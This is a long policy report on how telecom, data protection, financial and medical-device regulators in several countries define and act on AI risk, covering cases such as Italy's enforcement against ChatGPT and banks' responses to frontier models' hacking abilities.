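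The order gave the FCC 90 days to open the proceeding after the Commerce Department published its evaluation of state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It is unclear whether the FCC did so in 2026, but the Federal Trade Commission did publish a proposed statement on state AI laws under the same order. Preemption was still in dispute in early December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covered a debate between a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate.

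A disclosure standard for models would take the FCC well beyond its usual field. The 1991 Act covers people who make calls, and section 253 protects companies that provide telecom service. A company that trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet may do neither. The executive order could not widen the FCC's powers, so to make the standard binding, the commission would have to find authority for it in existing statutes. It would also have to answer the attorneys general's point about information services.

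The FCC's record only partly supports the claim that mandates determine what agencies treat as AI risk. In 2024, under a Democratic majority, the commission brought AI voices under the robocall law and proposed labels for AI in political advertisements. Under a Republican majority, it has asked whether state AI laws are an obstacle and considered relaxing the consent rule. The relevant statutes did not change, so politics probably explains the shift. But the statutes still affected what each majority could plausibly do. Both worked through calls, broadcasters and telecom service, and neither has produced an FCC rule on what a frontier model can do.

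### Brazil's ethical guidelines

Brazil's telecom regulator, Anatel, has taken a softer approach. Its Public Consultation No. 31 concerned ethical guidelines for AI in telecoms, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Public Consultation No. 31 on AI and Telecom Services*. The guidelines are on the regulatory agenda for 2025–2026 and cover every stage of delivering a telecom service.

Ethics covers more than cybersecurity or consent to calls. A fairness guideline could address a beamforming model that neglects poorer districts, a problem India's reporting rules do not cover. But guidelines are soft law, so an operator that ignored them would not necessarily face a penalty. They also still concern AI in the delivery of telecom services, so Anatel widened the range of harms while staying in its own sector.

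### An Indian regulator that looked beyond telecoms

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is the clearest counterexample. In June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications asked it how AI and big data could help run networks by improving service quality, use of the radio spectrum, and network security and reliability. When TRAI answered in July 2023, it recommended regulating AI across the entire economy.

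TRAI (2023) explained that AI would also affect health, finance, transport, education and farming, and that a framework for telecoms "cannot be treated in isolation". It called for an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, with power to make regulations. It also proposed binding legal duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people. TRAI is a telecom regulator but looked beyond its own sector, which suggests that a statute does not always limit what officials recognise as a risk.

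TRAI could look well beyond its mandate because it was giving advice, which does not need an addressee or a trigger, but it could not enforce anything there. Even within telecoms, it faced the usual limits on its powers. It recommended using AI to detect bulk spam and scam messages, but said the government would first have to amend the telegraph law and operators' licences so that TRAI could order companies to do it.

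TRAI also stood to gain from its proposal. In its full recommendations, though not in the press release, it argued that too many statutory bodies cause confusion and that the TRAI Act should therefore be changed to give the new authority's work to TRAI itself. Germany has since chosen its network regulator to supervise AI, so the idea is not strange, but TRAI's interest in the outcome makes the proposal look less like a disinterested view of AI risk.

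The authority that TRAI recommended in 2023 would have had other duties besides safety. TRAI had proposed a council in 2022 to promote the digitisation, sharing and sale of data, and it now wanted to rename that council and have it regulate AI too. An illustrative table in the recommendations applied all five principles of responsible AI to high-risk uses, such as systems dealing with public health, but only transparency and explainability to low-risk uses, such as a chatbot. By that table, a chat app that encouraged a user's delusions would not have had to meet the principle of safety.

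The government has not taken up the proposal so far. In August 2025 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said the recommendations were still under review, according to ANI's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025). Agarwal and Nene saw no clear plan for a general AI law in India and asked for a much narrower duty to report serious AI failures in telecom networks to TRAI or the government's telecom engineering centre.

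## How do data protection authorities define AI risk?

Data protection authorities enforce the laws on how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people. They were among the first regulators to act against a general-purpose model. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, so the Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018.

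The GDPR let the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, act directly against an AI provider, which sector regulators usually cannot do. The law places duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how personal data are used, in any industry. A company that trains a language model is usually a controller, because text from the web contains a lot of information about people. According to the Garante's final decision on ChatGPT, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said that over 99% of its initial training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. The company added that it could not exclude all personal information in advance, because the model needed some to learn how language works and to answer questions.

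Most GDPR duties apply as soon as a company begins processing personal data, whereas India's duty to report to its data protection authority starts only when personal data leak. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only after Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, replied that a free website open to the whole world offers a service to people in the EU from its first day.

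### The Italian case against ChatGPT

The case started with a software bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their bank cards. The bug may have affected 440 people in Italy.

The emergency order of 30 March covered much more than the bug. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, that it had no legal basis for training on that data, and that ChatGPT produced false information about some people. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

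The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, let both object to the use of their data, and offer a way to correct false information about a person, or to erase it if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to ask users their age. The other two conditions were a plan to verify users' ages and a public information campaign in the Italian media.

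OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven. It had published a notice about training, added online forms for objections and deletion, and named its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed. OpenAI later hired a firm, Yoti, to check ages in Italy from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

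The Garante kept investigating and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. Its decision treated concerns about a chatbot as data protection violations.

| Worry about ChatGPT | Legal ground | Garante's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers saw users' details | Failure to notify the Italian authority of a breach | Violation |
| The model learned from people's data | No legal basis identified before launch | Violation, but the validity of the basis chosen later went to Ireland |
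| People did not know about the training | Lack of transparency | Violation |
| Children might receive unsuitable answers | No age checks | Violation |
| The chatbot made false statements about people | Inaccurate personal data | Sent to Ireland |

A fifth violation concerned the information campaign, which OpenAI had run without agreeing its content with the Garante.

The Garante initially feared that children would read answers unsuited to their development, but in the final decision its finding on age checks relied largely on contract law. OpenAI's legal basis for providing the service was its contract with each user, and its terms required parental permission for anyone under 18. Without age checks, OpenAI could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent because OpenAI had not relied on consent.

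The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The first draft of the company's assessment dated from 24 February 2023. The Garante did not rule that training on people's web pages was unlawful, so a company with the same model and training data but better paperwork might have avoided this finding.

None of the Garante's grounds for acting against OpenAI covered dangerous help to adults, biased answers or bad medical advice. In its defence, OpenAI described filters for hateful and violent content and outside experts who had tried to provoke harmful answers, but it offered these as evidence that it protected children and other users' data rights. The Garante recorded the measures without judging how well they worked. It probably knew about the other dangers, because the defence cited OpenAI's safety report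 on its GPT-4 model, which discussed weapons and cyberattacks.

In February 2023 the Garante had taken a similar approach to Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. The regulator treated replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people as possible breaches of the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, children's consent and data protection by design. Privacy authorities have since opened inquiries into the chatbot Grok.

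### Why the fine failed in court

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante notified the company of its charges.

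The Garante tried to divide the case, keeping the violations it considered complete before that date and sending Ireland those it considered ongoing, including inaccuracy. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a first-instance court, annulled the whole decision. The judge held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have transferred all of it once Ireland took over, because it had not yet reached a final decision. Dividing the case would have made an agency's jurisdiction depend on how it classified each violation, which is hard to settle before examining the merits.

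The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, a point legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in an analysis reported by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

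The 2023 order had far more practical effect than the fine. It changed the product within a month, and OpenAI later told the Garante that the measures had become a lasting part of how the company works. The fine came about a year and a half after the order, and the court suspended it before annulling it. The case shows that a data protection authority can quickly get a frontier provider to change its product, but it settled very little about what the GDPR requires of a model.

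### When does a model contain personal data?

The Irish authority had meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for a common position on AI models. The board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) three days before the Garante announced its fine. The opinion guides national authorities but leaves them to reach most conclusions case by case. It is soft law, but it may carry weight in court. The Rome judge relied on an earlier EDPB opinion, which she called an authoritative guide to interpretation.

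The first issue was whether a trained model is itself personal data. A model stores numbers that represent patterns in its training text, rather than the text as a set of files, and OpenAI had told the Garante that its model was not a database. The board replied that personal information can remain "absorbed" in those numbers, and pointed to research in which people extracted training data from models.

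A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by asking it questions. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a firm's employees can use. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one designed to imitate a particular person's voice from their recordings.

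A company that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. An authority can ask how the company chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used training methods that limit what the model can learn about any one person. The authority can also look at how the model withstood known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If the company's records do not support its claim, the authority may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

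### The legitimate interest test

Asking everyone mentioned on the web for consent is impractical, so developers tend to rely on legitimate interest, as OpenAI did. The EDPB told authorities to apply a three-step test, and the company must pass every step.

The company first has to name an interest that is lawful, clearly described, and real and present. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The company then has to show that it needs the personal data. If a model that does not process personal data would achieve the same purpose, the processing is unnecessary. Otherwise, the authority checks whether the company could use less data or a less intrusive method.

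Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. It considers how sensitive the data is and whether people could reasonably expect it to be used this way. Someone who posted on a small forum years ago may not know that the post is still public. A company can improve its position with safeguards that the law does not already require, such as letting people object before it collects any data or leaving out websites whose owners have opted out of scraping.

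This balancing step lets authorities consider much wider AI risks. The board mentioned harm to the mental health of vulnerable people, discrimination in hiring, and danger to people's safety when somebody uses a model maliciously. It suggested that authorities check whether a provider has controls against deepfakes, phishing and manipulative agents. But authorities consider these risks only when deciding whether a company may process personal data. A company that relies on another legal basis, such as a contract, does not face the test.

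### What happens if the training was unlawful?

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the company, restrict its processing or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. On paper, the power to order a model's erasure is one of the strongest any existing agency has over a frontier model.

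When a company trains a model on personal data it took unlawfully, the effect on later use depends on whether personal data remain in the model and who is using it. If the same company runs the model, the authority has to decide how far the original violation affects the later processing. People whose data the company took unlawfully are less likely to expect further use of it, which counts against the company in the balancing test.

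A deployer can also be responsible. A bank that buys a model containing personal data should make appropriate checks that the provider trained it lawfully. The bank could hardly claim ignorance if a court or regulator had already found a violation. Data protection law therefore gives the bank a reason to ask where the training data came from, but not whether the model can find flaws in computer code.

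In the third case, the company trains a model unlawfully but then anonymizes it. The authority can still punish the training. But if running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier violation should not affect later use.

### Is a false statement an accuracy breach?

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named teacher in Turin has been convicted of fraud, its answer is information about an identifiable person. It can therefore be inaccurate personal data even if the model made it up.

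Data protection law suits this case in one respect, because it gives the teacher a right to complain without having to prove that the answer harmed her. The word "purpose" is harder to apply. OpenAI argued that nobody should treat ChatGPT as an accurate source, and that it had warned users of mistakes since the launch. According to the Garante, an EDPB taskforce accepted in 2024 that the purpose of training was not necessarily to provide accurate information. The taskforce also found that users were likely to believe the answers anyway. In the taskforce's view, warnings help with transparency but do not release the company from the duty of accuracy.

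Correcting an error is also harder in an AI model than in an ordinary customer database, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it. OpenAI said that it tries to correct errors with further training and, if that fails, stops the person's information from appearing in answers. Blocking the information would keep the false conviction out of answers about the teacher, but it could also remove true information that she wants people to find.

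The largest mismatch is over which false statements count. If the same chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the mistake could kill, but it is not about an identifiable person. For an engineer, this answer and a false statement about a person have the same fault: the model produces plausible text whether or not it is true. OpenAI's defence cited a study that found its models made things up less often than their main competitors. That average is little help in judging whether the company dealt properly with the teacher's complaint, and a model that never misdescribed anyone could still give deadly advice about mushrooms.

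The Italian case never tested any of this in court. The Garante classified inaccuracy as a continuing violation and left it to Ireland.

### South Korea, Britain and Dubai

Data protection authorities elsewhere have focused on similar dangers. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea, on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission also criticised DeepSeek for not letting users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and for not checking whether users were under 14. DeepSeek made changes, and downloads resumed later in April.

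Security researchers had also found that DeepSeek's model could easily be made to give harmful answers, but the commission's case was about data. Its list is much like the Garante's, with an added emphasis on transfers abroad, although the two authorities dealt with different companies in different political settings. This similarity supports the claim that mandates influence what agencies count as AI risk. The evidence would be stronger if the cases were fully independent, but South Korean law resembles the GDPR and privacy regulators follow each other's work. The Garante had also ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January.

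Britain's planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions will have more legal force than ordinary guidance. Breaking such a code is not unlawful in itself, but courts and the ICO must take it into account where relevant. The code will cover good practice in processing personal data, so the ICO could use it to explain what a lender must do when a computer rejects someone's application, but not to limit a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

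The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws, has gone further by writing AI into its data protection rules. A 2023 addition to the regulations covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" that process personal data. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system, and the system must meet principles such as fairness, security and accountability. High-risk uses also require certification and an officer responsible for the system. Binding rules that bear on general-purpose AI are fairly unusual; in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law.

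These duties look more like an AI law than anything the Garante could apply in 2023. But they still apply only to the processing of personal data, and only within the financial centre's jurisdiction. A legislature can give a data protection authority specific duties for AI without removing the main limit on its mandate, which is that personal data must be involved.

### A dangerous model trained without personal data

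Suppose a company trains a model on chemistry and biology texts after removing everything about identifiable people. The model then gives a user accurate, detailed help with producing a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory.

A European authority could start by asking for proof that the training data contained no personal data. If the company had missed some researchers' names, the GDPR would apply to the training. In an extreme case, the authority might order the company to erase the model. But the company could train a new one without the names, and it would give the same laboratory help.

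If the company's claim is true, the GDPR does not cover the training, and the model contains no personal data. The EDPB limited its opinion to models trained on personal data. The authority could still act on the chat service around the model, because accounts and conversations are usually personal data. It could examine how long the company keeps conversations, how well it protects them and what it tells users. A serious violation might justify an order like the Italian one of 2023, which could take the service offline temporarily. But the order would be for the privacy violation, not the dangerous answer, and the company could bring the service back once it had dealt with the privacy problem.

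An ambitious authority might try to regulate biological risk indirectly, through the balancing test for legitimate interest. If the company relied on legitimate interest to keep conversations, the authority could ask what it does to prevent malicious use, which the EDPB lists among the relevant considerations. But the test protects the people whose data the company processes, and most victims of a pathogen would never have used the chatbot. A court might well reject this approach. The company could also avoid the argument by releasing the model for download, since it would then not handle users' conversations.

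Data protection law can complicate efforts to stop people from using AI for help with pathogens. To find these users, a company has to read or scan conversations, which counts as processing personal data. OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interest to prevent crime and misuse, and an authority would probably accept that purpose if the monitoring was proportionate. The authority would have clear powers to restrict the monitoring, but none to make the company remove the model's knowledge of pathogens.

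## How do financial supervisors define AI risk?

Financial supervisors oversee banks, insurers and investment firms. Broadly, their statutes protect the firms' customers, the soundness of each firm and the stability of the financial system. Supervisors had sorted the risks of computer systems into three categories long before chatbots, and they have mostly fitted AI into those categories.

Model risk is the danger that a firm relies on a faulty model or misuses a good one. A bank that trains a lending model on ten years of low unemployment may underestimate how many borrowers will default in a recession. Third-party and operational risk covers failures in the systems and suppliers that a firm needs to stay open, such as a cyberattack or a power cut at a cloud company. Supervisors often use the term operational resilience for a firm's ability to keep important services running through disruption.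 Financial stability risk arises when many firms get into trouble together, sometimes because each did something that looked sensible on its own.

AI agents that trade in financial markets could create this last kind of risk. If many traders use agents built on similar models, the agents may react to the same bad news by selling the same shares. Prices would then fall, prompting the agents to sell more. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when agents would "herd" like this, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole system, has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

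The Bank is also monitoring how much AI development relies on borrowed money and how exposed private lenders are to it. Lenders could lose money if AI companies earn less than expected, even if no model malfunctions. This is an obvious AI risk for a central bank to consider, though privacy and telecoms regulators have little reason to include it.

### American model risk guidance leaves out chatbots

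The main American document on model risk is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other banking agencies published on 17 April to replace a 2011 version. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It defines "model risk" as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which may come from decisions based on a model's output.

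A bank's model for predicting which borrowers will default, for example, has more inherent risk if it is more complex, relies on more assumptions or uses more flawed data. The bank also considers exposure, meaning how much of its business depends on the model's output, and purpose. Models that help the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally carry more risk. Exposure and purpose together determine how material a model is, and the bank should check material models more rigorously. Even an accurate model can be high-risk if staff use it for the wrong task.

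To check, or validate, a model, experts who are independent enough to criticise its developers examine its design and data. They compare its predictions with what later happened and monitor whether its performance declines as conditions change. The bank should also review its models together, since several may depend on the same data and go wrong at once.

This suits a default model well, because the bank can eventually count the defaults. A model that writes savings advice is much harder to check this way, and the agencies did not try to explain how to do it. In a footnote, they excluded generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and AI agents from the guidance, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning.

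American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many AI problems themselves, especially those involving agents. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies do plan to ask for public input on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The three agencies excluded chatbots even though they could have written guidance on them, since they already supervise the banks, whatever software the banks use. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply regardless of technology, and the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Supervisors with fairly similar jobs thus drew the boundary in different places. The American agencies gave novelty as their reason, but their definition of a model as something that produces an estimate probably made chatbots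 easier to leave out.

### How a hacking threat became a patching job

In April 2026 major British banks held talks with regulators and national security bodies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found decades-old software flaws, as Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported. When someone finds a flaw, the software's maker writes a fix, called a patch, which each bank has to test and install before attackers can exploit the flaw. Banks used to have some time for this, but the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, warned that AI can now write an attack in minutes or hours, when human experts once needed days or weeks.

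On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, published a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. The FCA and its co-signatories judged that the hacking abilities of these models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They told regulated firms to act in several areas:

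- Boards should understand the threat well enough to set strategy, and spending should reflect it, including the danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support.
- Technical staff should find, rank and fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, without causing new disruption.
- Firms should know which outside software and services run in their networks, including open-source code, and be ready to deal with many supplier flaws at once.
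- They should limit access to their systems, consider AI-enabled defences and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance. All these instructions are for banks, insurers, market infrastructures such as payment systems, and other regulated firms. The authorities did not ask the developer of a frontier model to test it before release, restrict who could use it or warn banks about flaws it had found. They also did not claim to be adding duties for the banks, and a footnote describes the note as "not intended to introduce new expectations".

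The EU responded in July. On 7 July, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, backed the ESRB's warning in *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) also wrote to the largest banks that month and gave them until the end of October to submit a "comprehensive action plan", according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*.

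On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities published their own advice, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which covers much the same ground as the British statement in more detail. It says financial firms should consider scanning for flaws continuously instead of periodically, and keeping their source code confidential so that attackers cannot use a model to search it for weaknesses. Firms should also rehearse the failure of several systems at once, because many recovery plans assume that only one will fail, and should ensure that backups are not open to the same attack as the main system. These suggestions appear in an annex, which states that it "does not establish additional requirements".

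The European authorities could point to a law that covers AI developers. The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties on transparency, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The European Commission enforces those duties, and the financial authorities did not add to them. Britain has no equivalent law, so its joint statement could not refer firms to one.

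Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* reported more warnings around the OpenAI model's release in September. Australian regulators said that flaws that might once have taken experts months to find could now be found and exploited in minutes. The FCA warned that frontier AI was exposing firms' existing weaknesses. AI developers were giving banks much the same advice as the regulators. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft were among more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter urging businesses to improve their security within "a limited window".

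Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation but cannot bind its members. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he raised the concern that many countries have no protocols for managing the "development, release, and deployment" of advanced models. This concern is about developers and the governments that oversee them, but he asked financial institutions, market infrastructures and technology providers to act, by fixing flaws faster and preparing for several firms failing at once. He had no power to address the danger at its source, and neither did India's telecom regulator when it recommended AI rules for the whole economy.

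Supervisors had good reason to focus on banks' own security. Only a bank can patch its own systems, and it would need to do so even if every developer had strict legal duties, because a criminal might use a stolen or downloaded model. Waiting for a law on frontier models would have left customers exposed. But their mandates led supervisors to treat a new ability in AI models as a problem of bank maintenance. A minister who read only their statements could easily conclude that better maintenance was the whole answer, even though hacking ability is also a risk of the model itself, whoever its targets are.

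### Why do banks follow guidance that creates no new rules?

The British statement and the EU annex are soft law, but a bank would be unwise to ignore them. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) advised that the May statement sends "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, which are binding. If a bank leaves a known flaw open for months and an attack then stops its payments, the supervisor can investigate a breach of the operational resilience rules, and the bank will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

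The supervisory relationship also lasts for years. A supervisor reads a bank's reports, questions its directors, inspects its systems and decides which weaknesses the bank must fix first. The ECB used this relationship to respond to frontier AI, sending chief executives a letter that told them to promptly address open findings from on-site inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 test of how banks would cope with a cyberattack. The banks already knew about these problems, but the letter made it harder to put off fixing them.

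American agencies have chosen to apply less of this pressure, at least on model risk. In their April guidance, they promise that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They kept the power to act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. A bank's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the bank can safely ignore the guidance until something goes wrong. How much soft law matters therefore depends a good deal on the agency that issues it.

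This pressure works on firms that a financial supervisor already oversees. A company that only develops models has no banking licence to protect and no supervisor reading its monthly figures, so it could ignore the same statement from the FCA.

South Korea's financial AI guidelines also rely on the supervisory relationship, but they call for reports of AI incidents that could become systemic, which the British and EU statements do not stress. This reporting trigger is wider than the one in India's telecom security rules. In principle, a Korean bank should report a faulty trading agent even if nobody has attacked it and no data have leaked. But a chatbot that gives one customer terrible advice would probably not qualify, because the trigger is based on financial stability.

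A single bank may also struggle to recognise a systemic incident, because it may not know that twenty other lenders installed the same faulty update that week. The supervisor could see the pattern if they all reported their problems, but each might decide that its own was too small to report.

### Were British regulators waiting to see?

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) in January, before the alarm over Mythos. The MPs accused financial regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" and warned that the public and the financial system were "exposed to potential serious harm". They wanted the Treasury to use its powers to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of 2026.

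On 1 April, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see how AI would affect finance. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that the effects would be broad and complex, but pointed to the Bank's heavy investment in analysing the risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, had also made AI adoption one of its priorities for 2026.

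The FCA told the committee that it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology was changing so quickly. But it agreed to share examples of good practice, since MPs had asked for clearer advice on how existing rules apply to AI. The Treasury replied that those rules already required firms to manage technology risks.

The Bank's argument was more convincing on research and monitoring, because it was studying herding, surveying firms' use of AI and raising the subject with the firms it supervises. The committee had a stronger case about the unused powers. Its chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", which had still not designated any critical supplier more than a year after the regime came into force.

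### Can supervisors reach the companies that supply AI?

Financial firms buy much of their AI from outside. In November, Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a Bank of England and FCA survey had found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms. A fault at a popular supplier could therefore affect many important systems at once, and supervising each bank separately would do little to prevent that.

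Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023 for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make and enforce rules for those suppliers, demand information from them and investigate them, according to HM Treasury (2024). The regulators could not have gained this authority over suppliers by reinterpreting their old powers.

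The UK's critical third parties (CTP) regime came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. These five companies supply services such as investment software, market data and payments technology.

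Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine critical third parties that the Treasury has designated. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but the Treasury designated their cloud businesses, and regulators can oversee only the systemic services those businesses provide to finance. A cloud company's model service might count as systemic if enough banks came to depend on it. The committee welcomed the July designations but suggested that the government may later need to designate specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The law doesn't limit the number of designations, though the Treasury expects it to stay small.

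Designating OpenAI or Anthropic as critical third parties would address only some of the danger. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight concerns the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms. Regulators could ask whether a bank's AI adviser would keep working during an outage, and how quickly the developer would tell customers about a major incident. They would have much less basis for asking whether the same model could help a criminal break into a bank. A model that no bank buys could pose that threat to the whole sector without meeting the test for designation.

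The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) used these to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most. In November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre, telecoms and financial technology companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

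Morgan Lewis' *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) observed that some suppliers that arguably met the criteria were missing from the list. It suggested that supervisors might watch companies further down the supply chain by checking how designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. This could give supervisors an indirect view of an AI developer that sells its model through a large cloud company. The authorities update the list every year, so they can add an AI developer if enough financial firms come to rely on it.

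By July 2026 the European authorities had asked relevant designated suppliers how they were dealing with the new hacking threat, and had begun adding AI risks to the methods used to examine suppliers. The 2027 examinations should test how well prepared the suppliers are. Here too, supervisors treat the supplier as a possible victim whose failure would hurt banks. A cloud company that also develops a frontier model may face detailed questions about its defences but very few about how its own model could harm others.

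In the United States, supervisors' authority over vendors depends on what kind of lender buys the product. Federal banking agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (non-profit lenders owned by their members), has no such power. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, warned in a 2025 report on AI in finance that this limits the NCUA's ability to oversee the AI that credit unions buy. Congress gave the NCUA temporary authority over vendors in 1998 to prepare for the millennium bug, but let it expire at the end of 2001. The GAO first asked Congress to grant the power in 2015 and repeated the request in 2025.

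The GAO also found the credit union agency's guidance on model risk too limited in scope and detail. The agency can improve its guidance without new legislation, but it needs Congress to give it the power to inspect vendors. Until then, if a company sells the same AI savings adviser to a bank and a credit union, federal examiners might be able to inspect its work for the bank but not for the credit union.

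## When does a language model count as a medical device?

Medical device law, like American bank supervision, can treat identical software differently, but under device law the treatment depends mainly on what the seller claims. A company can build two products on the same language model, with the same weights in both, and need clinical evidence for one but no approval for the other.

Whether a language model counts as a medical device depends on what it is meant to do, which European law calls its "intended purpose" and American law calls its "intended use". The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the American statute, which defines a device as a machine, implant or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating, curing or preventing disease. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation lists similar purposes and expressly includes software.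 Officials look for the purpose in the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble says that general software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces 2002 regulations that also depend on what the manufacturer intends.

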